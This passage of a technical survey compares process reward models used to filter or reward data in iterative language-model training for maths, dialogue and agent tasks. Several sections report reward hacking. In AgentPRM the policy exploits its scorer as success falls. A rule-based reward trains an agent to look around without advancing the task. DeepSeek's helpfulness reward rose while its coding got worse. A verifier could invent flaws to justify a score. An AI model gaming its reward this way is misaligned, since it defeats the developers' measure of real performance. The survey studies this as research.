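Guan and colleagues stopped after four rounds because they were running out of usable problems. They checked 20 of the unsolved problems, and 19 had wrong reference answers. The sample is small, but the true share is probably at least 75%, so more searching would have added little good data. The shortage of usable problems does not explain why the policy's gains had already shrunk by round 2, when a third of the training problems were still unsolved.

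Loss of variety is a better explanation in some of the other studies. In a separate run with a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, Tu and colleagues trained for six rounds on 8,000 problems, using only answer checks to choose the pairs. Accuracy had nearly levelled off after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7. It improved again when they raised the temperature to 1.0, and then to 1.2 for the last round. The problems and the answer check had not changed, so neither can have been the only obstacle. The paper does not report a run that stayed at 0.7, so it is unclear how much the higher temperatures helped.

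In B-STaR, adjusting only the temperature from round to round raised first-try accuracy on GSM8K from 46.8% to 53.1%, and adjusting only the score threshold raised it to 49.1%. On MATH, the two changes added 1.8 and 1.4 points respectively, and 4.6 points together. The chosen temperature started at 0.5 and mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 from the third round on. Using the final settings from the beginning gave only 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH, worse than the default, so a high temperature seems to help only once the policy is good enough.

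An outdated scorer could also hold back the policy. The way to check is to apply old and new scorers to the same policy:

- Tu and colleagues used each round's PRM and its predecessor to weight votes among the current policy's answers. The newer PRM was better by 0.3 to 0.5 points.
- In SAPO, the first scorer's labels conflicted with the third-round policy's own continuations on 56% to 61% of GSM8K solutions, depending on the model. With the third scorer, the figure was 51% to 55%.
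- In rStar-Math, with the policy held at its round 1 version, the scorer from round 4 reached 61.5% on OlympiadBench and the one from round 2 reached 52.7%.

Newer scorers were better in each case, though by very different amounts. The SAPO figures measure agreement with the policy rather than with human judgement. None of these tests shows that an old scorer slows the policy's learning. Testing that would take two parallel runs, one with a frozen scorer and one with an updated one. The PRIME experiment described earlier made this comparison, but it used the scores as rewards.

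### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Most of these studies change the policy, the scorer, the search and the dataset together, so improvement across rounds cannot be attributed to the filter alone. Comparisons within a single round are more informative, but they measure only whether final answers are correct. If a filter replaced correct answers reached through flawed reasoning with ones reached through sound reasoning, these comparisons would show no benefit unless accuracy also rose.

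When SAPO was run without the scorer, labelling solutions by their final answers instead, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.6% to 40.7% with Qwen and from 34.2% to 32.8% with Llama. On 1,319 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the filter's contribution could be close to zero.

Guan and colleagues found a larger effect. They fine-tuned the original Qwen model on three datasets, each with two correct solutions per problem and each generated with the policy from round 3. The last column averages their results on seven mathematics tests:

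| How the solutions were found and chosen | MATH | OlympiadBench | Seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, chosen at random | 72.4 | 41.0 | 51.6 |
| Sampled 32 times, ranked by an outcome reward model | 73.4 | 44.7 | 54.4 |
| Tree search, ranked by step values | 78.4 | 47.1 | 58.2 |

Ranking whole solutions added 2.8 points to the average, and tree search with step values added another 3.8. Half of the second gain comes from the small AIME 2024 test. A scorer also guided the tree search, which made up to 128 extra passes on hard problems, so its dataset probably includes problems that plain sampling never solved. A fourth dataset, chosen at random from the correct solutions in the search trees, would have separated the effect of the step-value filter from that of the search.

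## Studies of dialogue strategies and agent actions

Step scores for dialogue strategies and agent actions mostly measure how much a step helped. Few moves in a negotiation are correct or incorrect in the way a line of algebra is, because their effect depends on how the other side responds. The same is true of many actions by agents that search the web, repair software or move around a simulated house.

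### How EPO scores and weights strategies

*EPO* (Explicit Policy Optimization; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits a dialogue agent into two language models. At every turn, a strategy model with 8 billion parameters takes in the goal, the conversation so far and its own earlier strategies, then proposes a new strategy in ten words or fewer, such as winning sympathy with a personal story. The second model, for example GPT-4o, writes the reply and does not have to follow the strategy. Training changes only the strategy model, so the policy's steps are strategies.

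The dialogues take place in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals bargain, cooperate or try to persuade each other. Each character then receives a score from 0 to 10 for how far it achieved its goal.

GPT-4o also serves as the PRM. It reads the whole dialogue, all the strategies and the final score, then lists the strategies that were critical to achieving the goal. Those strategies get a label of 1 and the rest get 0. Unlike most PRMs, it evaluates the steps with access to the dialogue's outcome.

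The trainer turns the marks into weights. If $r_i$ is the mark of strategy $i$ and $T$ is the number of turns, the return of strategy $t$ is the discounted sum of its own mark and all later ones, and its advantage is that return divided by the largest in the dialogue:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i, \qquad A_t = \frac{R_t}{\max(R_1,\dots,R_T)}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. Training then minimises

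$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{A_t}{k_t}\,\log \pi(a_t|h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the strategy, $k_t$ is its length in tokens, and $h_t$ is everything the strategy model saw before writing it.

Suppose a dialogue has four turns and GPT-4o marks the second and fourth strategies as critical. The last two columns show the weights with a smaller discount.

| Turn | Mark | Return | Weight | Weight if γ = 0.5 | Weight if γ = 0 |
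|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 |

The unmarked first strategy gets almost twice the weight of the marked last one, because two critical strategies follow it. Only strategies after the last critical one get a weight of zero, and none gets a negative weight, so EPO is closer to weighted imitation than to a strict filter. It would become a strict filter with a discount factor of zero, because the weights would then equal the marks and the trainer would in effect mask every unmarked strategy.

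Because the discount is so close to 1, the position of the last strategy GPT-4o marked as critical can matter more than which earlier ones it marked. For example, if only the last of ten strategies in a dialogue is marked, all ten get weights between 0.91 and 1, but if only the first is marked, the other nine get zero weight.

Dividing by the largest return also removes most of the difference between good and bad dialogues. Any dialogue with at least one critical strategy has a top weight of 1, whether it scored 2 or 9. GPT-4o may mark fewer strategies when shown a low score, but its instructions are to mark the top strategies in every case, and Wang and colleagues describe no rule for dropping low-scoring dialogues.

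### EPO's results

Wang and colleagues tested the strategy model on 450 scenarios and on a hard set of 50, with GPT-4o writing the replies for both characters. The table gives average goal scores:

| Strategy model | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 8.16 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 6.50 | 8.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.76 | 8.28 |
| Outcome reward only | 6.95 | 8.50 |
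| PRM marks | 7.20 | 8.58 |
| PRM marks and self-play | 7.78 | 8.84 |

In the self-play version, two copies of the system talk to each other, GPT-4o marks the new strategies, and the trainer updates the strategy model before the next round. Test scores rose each round, but the gains shrank after the fifth.

The PRM itself added only 0.25 points on the hard scenarios and 0.08 across all scenarios, and every result comes from a single training run. If scores on the hard scenarios had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a guess, an average over 50 of them would have a standard error of about 0.28.

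The outcome-only run may also have been a weak comparison. If its only reward is the final score and the trainer applies the same formula, that score cancels when the trainer divides each return by the largest one. A four-turn dialogue would then get weights of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1 however badly it went, which is almost the same as imitating everything.

Self-play added a larger gain of 0.58 points on the hard scenarios. But Wang and colleagues report no self-play run without the PRM, so it is unclear how much the PRM's marks contributed to this gain.

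Wang and colleagues also report that goal completion in the training data rose over the rounds until the policy settled, and they describe this as an improvement in data quality. But goal completion measures outcomes, and because the policy helps generate the data, a policy that achieves its goals more often will produce dialogues with higher scores. The increase does not show whether the individual strategies were better or whether GPT-4o marked the right ones. They leave measures of the quality and variety of strategies to future work.

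A further problem is that GPT-4o both marks the strategies used in training and grades goal completion in the tests, so the policy may partly have learned what GPT-4o rates highly. GPT-4o also rates each character on six other dimensions, including believability, relationships and respect for social rules, and the overall score is the average of all seven. These other ratings give some reason for concern. On the hard scenarios, goal completion rose by 0.58 after self-play but the overall score stayed at 3.58, so the other six ratings must have fallen by about 0.58 in total. This did not happen on the full set, or when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the replies.

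The high scores also come from dialogues in which both characters had the strategy model. When only one had it, that character sometimes achieved less than its partner, particularly in competitive scenarios. Wang and colleagues suggest that the partner could infer the strategies from the conversation and exploit them. Training may therefore have made the characters better at finding agreements that suit both sides, but not at negotiating against a partner.

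In two other tests, a program checks the result instead of GPT-4o. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, and ALFWorld is a text-based house where it has to find and use objects. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model carrying out the actions, supervised fine-tuning gave an average reward of 64.4 on WebShop and 10.5 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's scores raised these averages to 66.9 and 14.2. The ALFWorld gain amounts to five tasks out of 134. Neither test included a run with outcome rewards alone.

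### Masking mistakes in failed coding runs

EPO barely filters its data, though it runs for several rounds. The clearest filter for agents is in JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, which ran for only one round. It trains a coding model on a stronger model's attempts to fix bugs in real software. The usual practice, rejection sampling, meant discarding the failed runs, which made up about 61% of the dataset used, SWE-smith. Yet in the 20 failed runs that the researchers read, at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. The rest were harmless or useful, such as finding the relevant files.

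To keep usable steps from failed runs, a critic model reads each run once and labels every step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. The trainer masks the mistakes and trains the student on all the other steps.

JetBrains Research fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on several mixtures and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The figures are averages over seven repeats:

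| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs, mistakes masked | 32.2% |

The best mixture contains twice as many runs as the set of successful runs, but the extra runs do not explain its lead. The same 10,000 runs without masking gave 28.5%, so masking added 3.7 points. Masking added 2 points when all the runs had failed.

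Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from imitating a stronger one, since even training on unmasked failed runs raised the score from 7.0% to 27.7%. A policy that learns from its own attempts has no stronger model to imitate, so masking might matter more or less than it did here. The critic also checked only failed runs. Successful runs can contain mistakes too, as one of JetBrains Research's examples shows, and the student still learned to imitate those.

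The critic has to be strict enough to remove harmful steps from the data, but not so strict that it also removes the useful steps that made the failed runs worth keeping. JetBrains Research advises tuning the critic's prompt, or a threshold on its confidence, separately for each dataset.

### Choosing pairs of search steps

*PRO-Step* uses the policy's own attempts, in a single round. The policy answers questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. Its PRM marks each step 1 or 0 based on whether the step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it.

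A tree search tries several next steps from the same point. Each step $s$ then gets the value

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat r(s),$$

where $\hat r(s)$ is the PRM's mark and $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value backed up from the paths through that step. It is based on how closely their final answers match the known answer, with a discount for longer paths and some credit for the PRM's marks on later steps. If two steps from the same point differ in value, they become a preference pair for DPO.

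A second test keeps a pair only if the preferred step leads to clearly better answers. The PRM can therefore cause a pair to be discarded but cannot reverse which step is preferred. Suppose one step has a backed-up value of 0.6 and a mark of 0, while its rival has 0.4 and a mark of 1. The totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so the rival wins, but the second test discards the pair if the first step's answers were better. If the first step's backed-up value were 0.8, it would win despite its mark. A flawed step that reliably leads to right answers can therefore still become the preferred example, which limits how well the method achieves its stated purpose of not rewarding flawed searches that happen to end well.

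With the PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions, averaged over five tests, compared with 32.7% without it. Raising the weight on the PRM's score from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 31.4%, while a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so differences of a point or two, including the gain from the PRM, may be largely variation between training runs.

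The outcome test made almost no difference to accuracy, but training took less compute because the test kept only 15,877 of 39,578 pairs. Training on all 39,578 gave an accuracy of 34.7%.

How the policy learned from the selected steps mattered more. Imitating only the preferred steps gave 30.2%, more than four points below training on pairs, so selection alone was not enough. Adding bad steps that had been rewritten with the help of the PRM's explanations was worse still. It lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, apparently because the rewritten searches no longer resembled what the policy would write on its own. The outcome test did not detect this mismatch because it checks only answers.

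### Retraining the scorer in AgentPRM

The other agent studies use step scores as rewards. They are relevant to filtering mainly because they show how scorers fail when a policy is trained to maximize their scores.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduced AgentPRM, which retrains its scorer in every round. The current policy makes 10,000 attempts at ALFWorld tasks. For each action, the target score is the average result of all the attempts that took that action after the same history. If three of five such attempts succeed, the target is 0.6 before discounting. This provides a Monte Carlo estimate of each step's value without running extra continuations, but an action that appears in only one attempt gets that attempt's result as its target.

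A new PRM learns to predict these targets, and online DPO then trains the policy to raise the PRM's score. During this training, the policy generates new responses and the PRM ranks them. Only the ranking enters the loss, but it isn't checked against outcomes, so the policy moves towards whatever the PRM ranks highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy, which generated the attempts used to train the PRM.

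The success rate of a Llama policy with only 3 billion parameters on 134 unseen tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds, with the last gain amounting to three more successes.

Within a round, progress eventually stopped or reversed. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the PRM's score on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit them, but all their scores rose together, so the problem was visible only in the actual success rate.

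When a PRM is used as a filter, a rising average score also does not prove that the kept data is improving, and comparing several similar PRMs may not reveal when it isn't. Choudhury says that retraining the PRM made further progress possible, but did not run the later rounds with the first PRM for comparison.

The policy's exploration also mattered, because a scorer can only choose among the actions that the policy tries. With the same PRM and starting policy, adding a short instruction to form a hypothesis and try different strategies during first-round training raised the peak success rate from 73.9% to 84%. Starting half of the training examples from situations that an expert had reached gave 82%. Each change achieved in one round nearly what AgentPRM otherwise needed two rounds to reach.

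### Scoring steps in data analysis

AgentPRM learns from outcomes, whereas a scorer that judges an agent's steps directly has to interpret what happened in the environment. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* identifies two ways existing PRMs get this wrong. They miss silent errors, where code runs normally but does the wrong thing. In one example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone on a map that contained no such zone. Existing PRMs also penalise useful exploration, such as a first attempt to read a file that fails because the agent guessed a column name.

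The paper's own scorer, DataPRM, can run code to inspect the data before it gives a score. It gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to an error that the agent can correct after seeing the result, and 0 to an irrecoverable error.

The paper tested several scorers by having each pick one of 4, 8 or 16 attempts at the same data-analysis task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Selection method | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
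|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

The small mathematics PRM selected worse candidates as their number grew. *PRO-Step* found the same with questions that require searching, where existing PRMs gave high scores to plausible claims that no document supported. Filtering with such a PRM could do more harm as the policy samples more rollouts.

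The DataPRM study also tested filters on the data that trains the scorer, about 7,000 examples. It tried three: a critic that reviewed the labels, a check for consistent outcomes and a check for consistent step labels. With 16 attempts to choose from, DataPRM solved 40.9% of tasks when trained on unfiltered data and between 39.3% and 40.0% when trained on filtered data. The check on step labels helped only with four attempts, raising the result from 37.1% to 38.0%.

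In mathematics, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter clearly improved a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. They had enough solutions to discard most of them, whereas DataPRM had little data to spare. DataPRM's labels may also have contained less noise to remove, because a language model judged the steps using examples checked by experts and agreed with people on 86 of 100 steps. The DataPRM paper attributes its result to lost variety.

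In reinforcement learning, half of the reward is the outcome and half is the mean of DataPRM's step scores. If the PRM and the answer check disagree about the last step, the trainer uses the answer check. An attempt with three perfect steps followed by a wrong final answer therefore earns 0.375 out of 1.

Entropy stayed higher with step scores than with outcome rewards alone (about 0.18 against 0.12), whereas blending reduced variety in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The reward also kept rising with step scores but stopped rising after about 200 updates without them. With step scores, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 78.7% and 64.8% on two data-analysis tests, higher than the outcome-only version on both. The score of 0.5 for correctable errors may have helped by reducing the penalty for exploration, and a scorer that inspects the data is probably harder to exploit than one that only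 reads the solution. The paper did not test either explanation in reinforcement learning.

### Adding credit for useful steps

Two methods from late 2026 add step-level credit to GRPO's advantages without changing the rollouts. Both use models that were not trained to score steps in these tasks.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, shows it the task, the full record of an attempt and the final result, and asks of each step whether it made progress. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

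$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in all attempts at that task. The trainer multiplies $c$ by a fixed weight and adds it to the step's advantage. The minimum of 0.1 prevents the problem that blending had when all scores were close. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99, which led to advantages of ±1 in the earlier example, would lead to credits of only ±0.1 here.

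With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld rooms seen during training, from 63.7% to 92.9% in unseen rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. The ALFWorld figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this area.

One reason for the large gain is that the untrained policy rarely succeeded. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Such groups provide no training signal when a filter is used and the reward comes only from the outcome check. DM-PRM's credit still distinguishes useful actions, such as opening the right cupboard, from unproductive ones, such as walking in circles.

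But direct rewards need careful design. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave a reward of 1 to any valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat, and 0 to all others. After 60 updates, success in seen rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The policy had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

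On WebShop, even the decision model's scores initially trained the agent to browse and avoid buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low and searches score high. Suppose purchases average 0.2, searches average 0.7, and all steps together have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An above-average purchase that scores 0.4 gets a credit of −0.4, while an average search gets +0.8. Fan and colleagues therefore compare each step only with steps of the same kind, which in this example changes the credits to +0.8 for the purchase and 0 for the search.

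A filter that applies one threshold to every kind of step would have the same flaw. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would mask nearly all purchases and keep most searches, although no attempt can succeed without a purchase.

Like EPO's PRM, the decision model receives the outcome of the attempt, but Fan and colleagues checked whether its scores simply reflected that outcome. On ALFWorld, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and useless actions scored the same in successful and failed attempts. However, the decision model is closed, its training data is unknown, and the experiments cover only one small policy and two tasks.

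Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trust the judge less. In their method, ProVer, a language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and just after it, and the current policy continues eight times from each point. The segment's estimated value is the difference between the two success rates:

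$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}.$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, the trainer adds it to the advantage of every token in the segment. Otherwise, the advantage doesn't change. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If two of eight continuations succeed from before a segment in a successful attempt and six of eight from after it, $\hat\Delta$ is 0.5 and the segment's tokens get an advantage of 1.125.

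Eight continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error for $\hat\Delta$ of about 0.22 in this example. Ignoring negative results also introduces a bias, because chance errors can only add credit. If a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time from either point, the segment still gets a bonus 40% of the time, and the average bonus over all such segments is about 0.10.

Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task. The table gives average success over the three:

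| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with ProVer's number of rollouts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch (a judge's scores used directly) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra rollouts alone did not help, and using the same judge model to score steps directly helped less than using it to choose which segments to measure. On the question-answering task, only 19.5% of randomly chosen segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of the judge's proposals. With random segments, the 4B model averaged 59.7%, no better than plain GRPO. The published error ranges come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so they understate the uncertainty.

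ProVer's test only determines which segments earn a bonus. Unlike a filter, it removes nothing from the training data. In a successful attempt, steps outside those segments keep their full positive advantage, even if they are mistakes. The test measures success, so a shortcut that reliably produces the right result will also pass.

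## What model developers report from large training runs

Most of the experiments described so far trained policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not hold for much larger models. In early tests for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the performance of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on the AIME competition, but models with 32, 230 and 671 billion improved substantially.

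Developers' technical reports can show that a company used a method in a large training run, or tried it and abandoned it. They rarely show how much the method contributed, because measuring that requires a second run without the method. Repeating the main run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, would take 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates would cost $202,000.

### Step filtering in Llama 3

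Meta used step scores to filter data when training its 405-billion-parameter model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After pretraining, the model went through six rounds of training in which Meta collected new human preferences, sampled responses from the latest models, fine-tuned on selected data and then trained on preference pairs with DPO.

For mathematics, Meta used Llama 3 to generate step-by-step solutions and check whether they were valid, and kept those with the right answer. Meta also trained outcome and stepwise reward models and used them to remove solutions with incorrect intermediate steps. For harder prompts, the stepwise models guided a tree search for valid solutions.

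The report gives no threshold, no rule for combining step scores and no figure for how much data the stepwise reward models removed. It does not specify which of the six rounds used them or compare the result with a model trained without them. The answer check or Llama 3's own verification could also have caught many of the solutions these models removed.

The report gives more detail about a filter on coding data. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only responses with both points. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. This is the drift towards easy problems that the theory predicts, although Meta gives no figures. To fix this, Meta revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Rewriting can also make results worse, as it did with the search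 steps in *PRO-Step*.

For general data, Meta used a reward model and a Llama judge, which often disagreed, and kept any example that either rated highly. Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter instead requires agreement. If two scorers each independently passed a quarter of the data, Meta's rule would keep 44% of it and a consensus rule 6%. Meta's rule loses fewer good examples but also keeps examples that either scorer mistakenly rated highly.

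Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. Instead, annotators compared or edited individual messages within a dialogue, which gave Meta step-level human feedback. In early coding experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta then added feedback from running the code, which is a more reliable check than a learned scorer.

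### Selecting whole answers in Qwen2.5-Math

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated selection with a reward model that scores whole answers. They write that the model offers feedback on "intermediate steps", but it produces one number per response and learns only from final answers. It is separate from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the step scorer discussed earlier.

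The reward model's training data covers 618,000 problems with six responses each. The loss compares correct and incorrect responses, using the same pairwise form that rStar-Math used for steps. A response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning counts as a good example, so the loss does not directly train the model to score it below a sound solution.

In each round, the best current policy generated several solutions to each problem. Where the answer was known, the trainer kept the top $k$ solutions that reached it. For synthetic problems without a known answer, the trainer used a weighted majority vote to pick the likely answer and kept the highest-scoring solutions that agreed with it, so a popular wrong answer could enter the data. The final set contained 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese solutions.

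The same reward model then supplied part of the reward in GRPO. If $r_m$ is its score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + r_v - 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A correct response earns 0.73 if the model scores it at 2 and 0.27 if the model scores it at −2. For incorrect responses, the rewards are −0.27 and −0.73. A wrong answer can never outrank a right one, but the policy still gains by raising the model's score.

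If every answer in a group were correct, that score alone would determine the advantages, as happened with blending. Such groups should have been rare at first, because Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that their fine-tuned models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. But once the success rate reached 95%, 19% of groups of 32 responses would be entirely correct.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% on seven English tests, compared with 58.5% for its predecessor, Qwen2-Math. The results don't show how much of this gain came from the added round of data selection, because the developers also switched to a better base model, expanded the pretraining data from 700 billion to more than a trillion tokens, and trained a new reward model on three times as many problems.

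### Why DeepSeek-R1 left out PRMs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful early attempts, for three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people do not scale.
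3. A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of process reward models (PRMs) were small relative to the computation they added, but it gave no figures for its PRM experiments. It also cautioned that its failure does not show that PRMs cannot work.

How steps are defined matters less for a filter that keeps or drops whole rollouts. Ye and colleagues split the text at line breaks and averaged the scores, so one badly placed boundary has little effect. Rewards for individual segments can be much more sensitive to where the boundaries fall, as Ding and colleagues found when they split responses at random. Masking also needs sensible boundaries because it accepts or rejects each step separately.

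Judging steps is as hard when filtering data as when assigning rewards, but a filter that runs between training rounds can use a slower, more accurate scorer. Scorers have also improved since DeepSeek's early tests. However, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes step-level supervision as costly, and as hard to define when it is unclear whether a step is correct.

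Reward hacking is usually a smaller risk when a process reward model filters data than when it supplies step rewards. Even for step rewards, the claim that reward hacking is inevitable seems too strong, given the successful experiments described earlier. But those experiments were much shorter than R1-Zero's training run. PRIME's run lasted 800 steps, less than a tenth as long, so it could have missed exploitation that develops slowly.

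DeepSeek's graph of reward hacking shows that the reward from a helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. This result shows that a learned reward can fail in a large run, but it is not evidence about scores for individual reasoning steps.

Running a PRM as a filter takes extra computation, but training on fewer rollouts can offset that computation, as it did in Ye and colleagues' second comparison.

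DeepSeek also concedes that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best responses. Rejection sampling with a PRM does the same thing before fine-tuning, so this supports using PRMs as filters. The support is limited because reranking tests usually measure whether answers are right, not whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek used rejection sampling in the final R1 pipeline, between two stages of reinforcement learning.

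A second failed attempt came closer to iterative data selection. DeepSeek used tree search guided by a value model to find answers, trained both the policy and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. Because there were far more possible continuations than in a game such as chess, DeepSeek limited the search at each point, which could trap the policy in poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to keep improving the policy.

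rStar-Math did complete four rounds of a similar process, though with a much smaller model and in mathematics only. Its requirement that every step run as code may explain some of the difference. Meta's use of tree search is easier to reconcile with DeepSeek's failure, because a search can supply good solutions to hard prompts even if repeating the process does not keep improving the scorer.

### Checking the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

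By November 2025, DeepSeek was using a learned model to score reasoning in mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its problems and then scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Because the verifier scores the proof as a whole, it needs no definition of a step. It can point to specific errors, but it is not a PRM in the sense used here.

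Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But the verifier could still earn this reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing problems to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems exist and support the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

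The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so the increase could partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

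$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table assumes the highest rating, $m = 1$:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

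Admitting an error earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing the error earns the highest reward. Training directly raises the verifier's score, so the score serves as a reward rather than a data filter.

Filtering comes in when DeepSeek retrains the verifier. As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so Shao and colleagues label its new proofs as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
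2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. Shao and colleagues discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeated checks help when the verifier misses an error only some of the time. If it finds a flaw in 30% of its analyses, eight independent attempts will all miss the flaw about 6% of the time. If it never detects the flaw, it will still give a 1 however many checks it runs. Repeated checking therefore reduces random mistakes much more than systematic ones, which do the most damage over repeated rounds.

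In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no agreement rate. They also used rejection sampling between rounds to combine the proving and verifying skills in one model, but do not describe how they chose the data.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that when policies and evaluators develop together, they can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines. DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier graded it above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. This is weak evidence because the model was trained to score well with that verifier.

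Human experts graded the competition proofs, and these results are much stronger. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The verifier's approval therefore predicted correctness well on these problems, but the results combine the effects of training and search. Shao and colleagues do not report a run with a frozen verifier or one without the meta-verifier.

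### Reports from 2026

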